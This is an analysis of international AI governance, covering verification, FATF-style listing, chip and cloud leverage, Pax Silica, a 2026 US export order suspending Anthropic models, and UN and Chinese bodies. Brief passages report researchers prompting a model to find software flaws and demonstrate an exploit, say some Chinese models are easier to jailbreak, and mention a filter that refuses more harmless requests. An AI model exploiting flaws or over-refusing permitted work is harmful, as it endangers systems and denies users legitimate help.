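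A promise to slow down needs much stronger checking, because a member that cheated could gain a great deal before anyone noticed. At the UN panel's estimated rate, the task capacity of AI agents grows three- to eightfold in a year. If one member kept up that pace while the others stood still, a breach discovered after a year might be impossible to reverse. Weak checking could even do harm, because honest members would fall behind while believing that everyone had stopped.

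Some promises are almost impossible to check. Trump and Xi have agreed that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, but no inspector could confirm that a weapon's software would still wait for a human in wartime. Both sides may keep the promise anyway if each fears an accident with its own weapons, but neither can safely rely on the other's word.

Some researchers in China are also interested in better checking. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which researchers in Beijing led with a colleague at Cambridge, calls for countries to coordinate verification so that others can check and compare safety commitments over time. It assessed 24 countries and found most weak on verification and compliance. The contributors do not speak for their governments, so the report is not evidence that Beijing would admit foreign inspectors.

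If governments cannot agree on the inspections a promise requires, they should probably make a smaller promise that they can check. For example, the United States and China could each declare a few of their largest data centres and let the other count the chips there. Each would learn whether the other's declarations were accurate before relying on them for anything more, though the counts would not show whether either had slowed down.

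## Making it costly to stay out or to break the rules

A state can keep breaking a promise even after others have proved the breach. A domestic court can fine a company and seize its assets if it refuses to pay, but international courts have no officers to enforce their rulings. A treaty such as the Council of Europe's AI convention can therefore be legally binding and still leave the other parties to respond to a breach.

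A club cannot create a legal duty, but if its members control something a state needs, they can punish that state for breaking the rules or staying out. In the ten-state example, the threat of losing a benefit worth 2.5 was enough to keep every member from leaving. The longest-running test of this idea is in finance, where a body without a treaty has persuaded most countries to change their banking laws.

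### How the Financial Action Task Force applies pressure

G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force at their Paris summit in July 1989, mainly because they were worried about drug money. In April 1990 it published 40 recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and having banks identify their customers. It added rules on terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks. It has only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies.

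The pressure builds in stages:

1. Officials from other countries evaluate a country's laws and visit it. They grade it on each of the 40 recommendations, and separately on 11 measures of how well its system works in practice.
2. A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve.
3. If it does not improve enough, the task force can put it on the "grey list", which it updates three times a year, and agree on an action plan with its government. A "black list" is for the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea.
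4. The country leaves the grey list once it has completed the plan and a visiting team has confirmed the changes.

Banks cause most of the economic harm that follows a listing, since the task force itself does not cut anyone off from the financial system. Uganda was on the grey list from 2020 to 2024. A bank there usually needs an account at a large international bank to make a payment in dollars. Large banks know that mistakes can be expensive, since HSBC paid US authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures in its money-laundering controls. When a country is listed, they tend to ask more questions about its payments, and some decide that the business is no longer worth keeping. Importers in the listed country then pay more and wait longer, and they complain to their government.

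The task force asks governments to take direct countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. It asks them only to take a country's grey-listing into account, but EU law requires extra checks on countries on the EU's own list, which closely follows the task force's.

The first lists, from 2000 and 2001, named 23 countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and Liechtenstein. All 23 had left by October 2006, most of them after passing new laws. Pakistan completed 34 action items to get off the grey list in 2022. Few treaty bodies have pressured so many governments into changing their laws.

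### How much a listing costs

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) made the best-known estimate in an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and used machine learning to choose which of the many differences between countries to adjust for. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, which would be $3.8 billion in a $50 billion economy.

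That figure may be too high. Countries tend to be listed when their institutions are in trouble, which also scares investors, and no statistical adjustment can completely separate the effect of the listing from the effect of the trouble. Other studies have found smaller effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) examined bank flows for 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found no significant effect on average.

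The lists' effect on laws seems clearer than their effect on money. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing in the way the standard requires. These comparisons probably miss some of the lists' effect, because a government that rushes through reforms during its year of warning never appears on a list.

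A listing probably hurts enough to persuade a small or medium-sized country that depends on foreign banks to comply, though nobody knows exactly how much it costs.

### Box-ticking and unequal treatment

A government gets off a list by satisfying the evaluators, which it can do without reducing crime. In 2022 the task force reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but their grades for practical results were much worse. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money. An AI list could easily lead dozens of countries to pass laws on AI model safety while hardly any of them could test a model. To prevent this, the evaluators would have to give practical grades at least as much weight as legal ones, perhaps by asking a country's institute to test a model whose dangerous abilities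 the evaluators already know.

The lists also hurt poor countries most, which have the weakest regulators and the fewest other ways to make payments. The task force partly accepted this criticism in October 2024, when it decided to review the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and to give them two years to improve instead of one.

A few governments write the rules for everyone and are rarely punished themselves. Membership does not guarantee protection, since Turkey and South Africa, both members, have spent time on the grey list. But the United States has never been listed, although evaluators gave it the lowest grade in 2016 for failing to find out who owns American companies. Congress passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine,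 but has not put it on either list despite repeated Ukrainian requests. The system is therefore a much better guide to disciplining a country like Pakistan than to disciplining a great power.

### What would play the part of the dollar in AI?

The threat of losing access to dollar banking puts strong pressure on countries because almost every country needs that access and a replacement would take decades to build. It also takes little political effort, since thousands of banks apply the pressure to protect themselves. AI has four possible equivalents.

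| What members could withhold | Who controls it | How fast a country could replace it | Main weakness as a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Companies in the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Years for the best chips, less for adequate ones | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with large Chinese rivals | Weeks or months, if another provider has room | Customers can move to a provider outside the club |
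| Frontier models | A few US companies, under US export law | Months | Free Chinese models are close behind |
| Entry to a large market | The EU, the US, China and other big economies | Slowly, since there are few markets of that size | Does little to a developer that sells nothing there |

Access to AI chips is the closest equivalent to access to the dollar as a source of leverage over countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them would leave nearly all of the electronics trade unaffected. A country cannot easily prepare for a cutoff by stockpiling, because a chip bought today may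 be outdated within a few years.

Cutting off cloud computing penalizes a country faster than banning chip exports, because a provider can close an account in an afternoon, while an export ban leaves the country with every chip it already has. A government could also order its cloud companies to limit only very large computing jobs, so that hospitals and shops in the punished country could carry on as before. But customers could switch to Chinese providers, which would welcome the business.

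Access to models is probably the weakest of the four. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese systems to match Anthropic's Fable 5 within months, and US export controls cannot restrict them. CEPA also pointed out that a complete ban on foreign users is hard to enforce, and that China had reportedly got access to Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable 5.

Governments without frontier developers can use their large markets as leverage. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, with new privacy notices and an age check. The changes were modest, but a single regulator in a medium-sized country got them from an American company within a month. An open-weight developer that earns nothing in Italy would have had little reason to respond.

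How quickly a government can replace a withheld good matters more than how much the cutoff hurts at first. Suppose a government gains 12 by breaking a rule and loses 1 for every month it goes without the good. If replacing the good takes three years, the government loses 36 and should keep the rule. If replacing it takes four months, the government loses only 4 and comes out 8 ahead. By this test, withholding chips could deter a serious breach and withholding models mostly could not, although an official who has to explain an outage to voters next week may not calculate this way.

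Cloud companies, unlike banks, also face no fines for serving careless customers in badly regulated countries, so a list of such countries would change little by itself. Members would first have to make their chip sellers and cloud companies liable for customers they failed to check. Members could require these checks only for very large orders, which only a few companies place.

The bigger difficulty is that the countries with the most capable developers are the hardest to punish. The United States controls most of these levers itself, and China is building replacements for them. The levers would work best against countries in between, such as one that tried to attract developers by promising not to regulate them. Even this limited use is worthwhile, because strict rules at home achieve less if developers can easily move abroad.

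### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a detailed proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or models. Participating states would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or rely on such AI in their supply chains. They could also stop selling those countries specialised inputs such as chips.

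Certifying a country is much less work than certifying its companies, since the organisation only has to check whether the national regulator does its job. Governments can also accept it more easily, because foreign inspectors do not need to enter every laboratory. Trager and colleagues model this partly on aviation, where it has worked. In May 2021 US regulators found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet the standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a treaty body. The United States then barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to its airports until September 2023, when the authority had fixed the problems.

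The main objection is that an import ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it. Losing some Mexican flights did little harm to American travellers. China exported about $3.6 trillion of goods in 2024. If it refused certification, a real ban would have to cover much of that, because a growing share of what its factories make involves AI. Governments would probably certify China on weak evidence or exempt the goods they needed most. Customs officers also cannot tell which model wrote the software in a washing machine. A ban based on how a product was made might also break world trade rules, unless it fitted one of their exceptions.

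The proposal would work better if its penalty were much narrower and banned only the sale of uncertified frontier models themselves. That ban would cover a few dozen easily identified products and cost far less, though it would put correspondingly less pressure on China. The proposal does not cover military AI, so a government could keep its certificate whatever risks it took in a military laboratory.

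### Making chips conditional

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would restrict exports instead of imports. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. He takes the design from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state that later came into compliance could buy the chips again.

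The agreement would build on existing export controls in four phases. Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique number and record its owners, starting with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then hold owners responsible for missing chips and audit some owners at random. Next, they would require security features in the chips, possibly including ways to confirm a chip's location or limit its use remotely. They would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only in the last phase. The early phases are useful even if the last never happens, which makes the proposal more practical than it first appears.

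Belfield discusses three objections to his own proposal. The agreement would encourage smuggling, home-grown chips and methods that need less computing power. It would divide the world into countries that are allowed a powerful technology and countries that are not, a familiar complaint about the nuclear treaty. And it could increase tension with China. He answers that the existing export controls already have all these drawbacks, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to get the controls lifted.

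The first objection has become much stronger since he wrote in September 2024. He said the whole scheme depended on progress continuing to require ever more computing power, and accepted that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the computing threshold that he treated as the usual trigger for extra scrutiny. He also thought China was years if not decades from making its own advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers still trail at the top end, but they already supply much of their home market. Chips still give governments strong leverage, but any government that plans to use it should expect it to weaken every year.

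China would also have to believe the promise to lift the controls. US officials defend those controls as a way to stay ahead, and a safety certificate would not remove that motive.

### Pax Silica has the levers but no safety rule

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest thing to a club of chip-producing countries. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, treats a reliable AI supply chain as essential to the members' economic security. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, which may explain part of the difference. By either count, Pax Silica has ties to all five places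 that Belfield's agreement would need.

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, called for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect them, and proposed five working groups. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

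Two of the five chip-producing places, Taiwan and the Netherlands, are missing from that list. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) reported that the US official in charge expected the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden to sign the following week. On 25 November, however, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) still described a text signed by the US and nine others. The Chinese newspaper called the group an exclusive small circle that was blockading the AI supply chain.

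That criticism overestimates Pax Silica, at least for now. It is not legally binding, and Bean, who supports it, found few tangible results. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that anyone had approved or spent. A more interesting part is a planned cargo verification system, starting in Panama, that would check shipments cryptographically and give trusted shippers faster clearance. Bean thinks its tracking data could help enforce export controls on chips. The first phase of Belfield's agreement requires roughly the same kind of record. In mid-November the system still had no confirmed contractor.

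In the published accounts, neither declaration makes chips or other benefits depend on how carefully a country regulates frontier models. Pax Silica's members could punish a careless country, but they have no safety rule to enforce. The Network has agreed on test methods but has no benefits to withhold. Connecting the two would be a natural step, for example by giving faster chip licences to countries whose institutes follow the Network's guide. Seven governments, counting the EU, already take part in both, but Canada and France belong only to the Network. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites French criticism of Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

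### The order that switched off two models

The United States showed in June 2026 how fast it can act alone. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department put both models under export controls.

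The order covered all foreign nationals, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

The concern came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could use one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models could do the same. Anthropic ran that test itself and had a strong incentive to play the problem down, although the company also says that government researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government restored Mythos to a group of more than 100 US companies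 and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

The order changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and quick warnings about serious flaws. Some of this continued existing work, but Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, saw the risk of another shutdown as one reason for the company to cooperate, especially as it was preparing to go public. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

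As a model for a club, the penalty on Anthropic was nearly the opposite of the Financial Action Task Force's approach. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, no warning period and no list of steps that would end the penalty. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a process set out in law. Foreign users suffered most of the harm, although they had broken no rule and their governments had no say.

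This makes the threat of losing access less effective in the future. Suppose access is worth 10 to a country. If rule-breakers face a 60% chance of losing it and everyone else is safe, keeping the rules is worth 6 on average. If countries that keep the rules also face a 40% chance, keeping them is worth only 2, and building their own models starts to look like the better investment. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios for *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the ban was imposed "arbitrarily and abruptly" and contradicted the administration's own plan to export American AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, also expected other countries' wish for independence to hinder that plan.

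Bitter argues that the order sped up efforts by other G7 members to depend less on the United States, and mentions the EU's InvestAI programme. That programme dates from February 2025, so the order can only have strengthened an existing worry about this dependence.

At the G7 summit a few days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. This would be the kind of exclusive benefit a club needs, but so far only the US government would decide who is trusted. Allies would have more reason to accept common rules if the United States promised not to cut off a member that followed them, or at least to give 90 days' notice except in an emergency. Chips could make such a promise harder to break. The hardware features Belfield lists include multiparty control, which might be set up so that no single government could disable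 another country's chips.

### What treaty bodies can do to a powerful state

Treaty bodies also have penalties, and many of these are stronger as written than any a club has. The table gives a prominent use of each.

| Power | Prominent case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling, with a right to retaliate | World Trade Organization against US steel tariffs, 2003 | The US withdrew the tariffs within a month |
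| Court judgment | International Court of Justice against the US over Nicaragua, 1986 | The US rejected it and vetoed a Security Council call to comply |
| Suspension of rights | Chemical weapons treaty against Syria, 2021 | Syria lost its vote, and its government did not come clean |
| Expulsion | Council of Europe against Russia, 2022 | Russia stopped answering to the human rights court |
| Referral to the Security Council | International Atomic Energy Agency on Iran, 2006 | UN sanctions within the year, but Iran continued enriching uranium |

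Only the first of these bound a great power, and the reason matters for AI. The World Trade Organization could not force the United States to comply, but its ruling against the United States gave the EU a legal right to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. The EU had chosen products from states that mattered in the next presidential election. Trade law has bound China in the same way. China dropped its export quotas on rare earths after losing a case in 2014.

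Even this success came only after the steel tariffs had been in force for 20 months, and the United States did not have to compensate anyone for them. In AI, a state could break a rule, lose the case and still keep the lead it had gained in the meantime. The procedure has since weakened because the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A losing government can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case.

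The Security Council can order sanctions that every state must apply, and no club can do the same. But the United States and China are both permanent members and can veto any measure against themselves, and the council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. If an AI treaty relied on referral to the council, the council could punish a smaller country that hid a dangerous project, provided neither power was protecting that country. The council took no action when the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Syria to it in 2011.

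For small and medium-sized countries, then, an effective penalty probably needs both forms. An impartial body would find that a country had broken a rule and limit how severe the response could be, as trade arbitrators do, and the countries with chips or large markets would impose the penalty. The impartial body would not have to be a court, since the Financial Action Task Force makes its findings through visiting officials and a published report.

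Neither clubs nor treaty bodies have much leverage over the United States or China beyond what each country can do to the other. If the two agreed to slow down and one cheated, the obvious penalty would be for the other to speed up again. This threat is believable, unlike those in the ten-state example, because the side that kept its promise would be falling behind. It deters cheating only if the honest side finds out while it can still catch up.

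## Gaining acceptance from countries and people outside the membership

A country will stop following a rule once it finds another chip supplier if fear of losing its supply was its only reason to comply. It may keep following the rule even then if it also thinks the body that set the rule had a right to do so. Even a club with strong penalties therefore needs some acceptance from outsiders. A club with no penalties, such as the Network, has little besides that acceptance to get outsiders to use its tests.

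### Three grounds for accepting a body's authority

People may accept a body's authority because they had a say in it (input legitimacy), because it delivers results they want (output legitimacy), or because it works fairly and openly (throughput legitimacy). The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished the first two in his work on the European Union, and Vivien Schmidt added the third in 2013.

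Treaty bodies usually give countries more of a say than informal clubs do, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it and most treaty bodies give each member one vote. But not all treaty bodies treat members equally. The International Monetary Fund allocates votes largely by the size of each member's economy. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs 85%.

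Treaty bodies also start with more transparent procedures, because anyone can read their rules on voting and money in the founding text. A club can be as open if it chooses. The Network publishes its testing guidance but does not appear to have published criteria for admitting new members.

Clubs' strongest argument for acceptance is their results. A few capable institutes can produce a safety test in months, and outsiders can use it without having helped fund it. But the most valuable safety results are hard to see, because nobody can point to an attack that a safeguard prevented.

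| Body | Who has a say | How openly it works | Results for outsiders so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten members | Publishes guidance, but its admission criteria are unclear | A free testing guide |
| G7 | Seven governments and the EU, with guests | Publishes statements after private talks | A code of conduct and company reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with accredited groups | Streams its meetings | A summary of countries' views |
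| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from every UN region | Publishes its findings | A first assessment |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any state that joins | The treaty sets out voting and funding | None yet |

A government can consent to a body that its people dislike or have never heard of, so a long list of member states is weak evidence that the public accepts the body.

### Which countries have no seat

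*Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined participation in seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, a G7 statement, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had taken part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

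That count is now out of date. The Global Partnership on AI, one of the seven initiatives, has grown from 15 members in 2020 to 46 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that more than 100 countries sent delegates to the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Most of the countries that signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding treaty had been among the 118.

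A new count would therefore be much lower, but it would exaggerate the change. Many of the newcomers have joined texts that others wrote, or forums that make no decisions. The Network, which does the most technical work on testing, has not grown. Its ten members include the EU, so it covers 35 states and leaves out 158 UN members.

Kenya is the Network's only African member and its only developing country. No country from Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia belongs, and India's absence is the most surprising. The Network can reasonably reply that it links institutes and most countries don't have one. But countries without the money or staff to open an institute are then shut out of the group that could best help them open one.

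Governments outside the club may also want something different from it. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its 2026 dialogue on AI. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions to use and govern AI.

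The ranking shows a split between governments and everyone else, rather than between poor countries that want growth and rich ones that want safety. According to IT-Online, submissions came from all the UN's regional groups. However, people who answer a UN consultation are probably more interested in AI policy than most people, so the ranking does not measure world public opinion.

The two priorities, capacity and safety, overlap more than the ranking suggests. A country that learns to test models in its own languages gains both. A club that offered this training would be useful to governments that want their own experts, even if they care little about loss of control.

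### The UN's forum and its scientific panel

The UN has done the most to include every country. UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly settled the details in a resolution in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

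The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, while one of the meeting's organisers gave the number of countries as 170. By either count, more than twenty members did not attend.

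Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* reports that accredited non-governmental groups could take part in the meeting and anyone could watch it online. This is very open compared with the G7 or the Network. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The Dialogue cannot make rules. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* explains that UN officials presented it as a complement to existing initiatives and that its mandate excludes military AI. Its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of it. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, their summary described emerging agreement that countries need to build capacity and not just get access to AI. This fairly describes what many governments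 want, but it does not commit them to act.

Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were nevertheless fairly positive. Several thought the meeting had given governments of the Global South their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found the meeting abstract and could not see what would follow.

The scientific panel has more to offer frontier safety. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it, and its first report covered seven subjects, from the science of AI to human rights. The panel attributed the divide between countries to their unequal power to influence how AI develops, as well as to unequal access. It also warned that it may be too late to act by the time there is clear evidence of a danger.

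Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. The resolution had also asked for findings that inform policy without prescribing it, as the UN climate panel's do. They were probably right. Governments that disagree about regulation can still accept the same account of what the models can do, but advice on licensing or export controls would have given several of them a reason to reject the whole report.

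A panel that makes no recommendations may still not be independent, because its choice of evidence can favour a government or a company. Two days after the Dialogue opened, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. The panel could answer much of this criticism by publishing its members' financial interests, its reasons for choosing topics and any findings on which members disagreed.

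The panel's findings also have no clear route into decisions. Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the Dialogue's work on safety. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complain that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks with no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal channel between the panel and the Dialogue before the next session, in New York in May 2027.

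Another proposal is for the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the G7's code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. A few governments and companies wrote most of these texts. If all UN members could discuss and amend them, outsiders would get a say in rules that already affect them, and nobody would have to draft new rules from scratch. The drawback is that 193 governments might remove the demanding parts of the Seoul commitments.

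The panel's mandate runs for three years, but the Dialogue, which is supposed to receive the panel's reports, has a mandate for only one more session. The panel will outlast the Dialogue unless the General Assembly renews the Dialogue's mandate.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's proposed organization is the only new treaty body of the three years to 2026 that covers only AI and is open to every state. The first 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

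Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to China's foreign ministry (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)).

The agreement's main terms, as the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) describes them, are simple:

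| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Headquarters | Shanghai |
| Organs | A Council of member states, which decides, and a Secretariat |
| Meetings | At least two-thirds of members must be present |
| Decisions | Consensus; if that fails, two-thirds of members present and voting |
| Joining | Open to all states, with the Council's approval |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| Funding | Yearly contributions from members, on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's; also gifts, including from companies, if the Council approves |
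| Leaving | At least one year's notice |

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to ratify it, so the agreement then needed two more.

This low threshold lets the organisation start quickly, but very few governments could make its first decisions. With three members, two could hold a valid meeting, and one could pass a decision if the other abstained. If all 29 original signatories had joined, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would be enough if everyone present voted. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just under two-thirds of 20.) Members that joined later would have to follow rules on staff and money that a few governments had chosen.

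The agreement gives the organisation a safety purpose but gives members hardly any safety duties. The organisation is to address AI risks collectively and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", though only in civilian uses. It may also coordinate members' governance rules and technical standards. The clearest duty Magliveras finds is to pay the yearly contribution. None of the terms he discusses requires a member to test a model, report an incident or admit an inspector.

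Before the signing, a writer on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposed an organisation of the same name with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The signed agreement allows for some harmonisation if members later agree on standards, but Magliveras mentions no monitoring.

China's case for the World AI Cooperation Organization is mainly about who gets a say and who shares in the benefits. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping told a conference the organisation was an answer to the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not be left to govern AI. China has also promised training for developing countries, cooperation centres and an AI system that warns of dangerous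 weather, according to *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of experts' views from the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

Critics doubt the organisation's substance and motives. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks it mostly collects projects that China already runs with individual countries. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects it to spread Chinese ideas of state control over information, even if it never writes any rules.

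SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists ten African states among the organisation's first 29 signatories and 13 among the first 37. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, who also saw the organisation as more show than commitment, were therefore wrong to say that few African countries had joined. No Western country is on the list, and neither are India and Nigeria, two of the largest countries of the Global South.

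SESEC, which represents European standards organisations in China, also cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the 37's population.

The charge of empty show seems fair so far on frontier safety, because none of the three work priorities that SESEC lists deals with dangerous models. But it is too early to dismiss the organisation as a way to help countries use AI, because it may deliver what governments told the UN they wanted most. Studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and Blablová thinks the organisation could improve safety by encouraging better testing as those models spread. A good test of its independence from Beijing would be whether it ever publishes a critical finding about a Chinese model.

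Kenya belongs to the Network and signed China's agreement, and Kazakhstan signed the agreement a few weeks after joining the US-led Pax Silica. This suggests that outsiders are not simply choosing a side. They may take what the United States and China each offer without accepting that either has the right to set the rules.

### Company chiefs as members and guests

Governments have increasingly included company heads in international talks on AI. The heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the New Delhi summit, and several had lunch with the G7 leaders in June. Companies also signed the Paris Declaration on equal terms with governments. In July the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members. Its members include the heads of state or government of countries such as Rwanda and Estonia, and executives from Nvidia,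 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

There are good reasons to include AI companies in meetings, since they built the models, hold the records of how the models behave and can switch them off. A government can promise that a developer will monitor its internal models, but only the developer can do the monitoring. If companies are absent, participants may also agree on a test that nobody can run.

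The objection is that companies would be writing their own rules, as with the testing standards they offered the G7. Companies know much more about the subject than most of the ministers they meet, so even an honest executive can steer officials towards rules that suit the company. Companies that support regulation still have a conflict of interest. Sam Altman called in New Delhi for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body might make the world safer, but costly rules can also keep smaller competitors out.

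The New Delhi summit showed that including companies does not guarantee attention to frontier safety. Executives spoke of human-level AI arriving within years. Developers promised to share insights about how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages, whereas at Seoul two years earlier, companies had promised to set limits on severe risks. The official New Delhi declaration did not mention frontier AI, according to IAPS.

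The summit suggests that companies rarely promise more than the attending governments ask of them. It is not clear evidence that the companies weakened the outcome, since the host wanted a summit about useful applications and the US delegation rejected global governance of AI.

A company's role should therefore depend on what the meeting is for. Companies should give evidence and make public promises about their own conduct, but governments should decide what counts as a safe model and whether a company has kept its promises. Banks have roughly this role in the Basel Committee's work. They comment on drafts, sometimes very effectively, while supervisors make the decisions.

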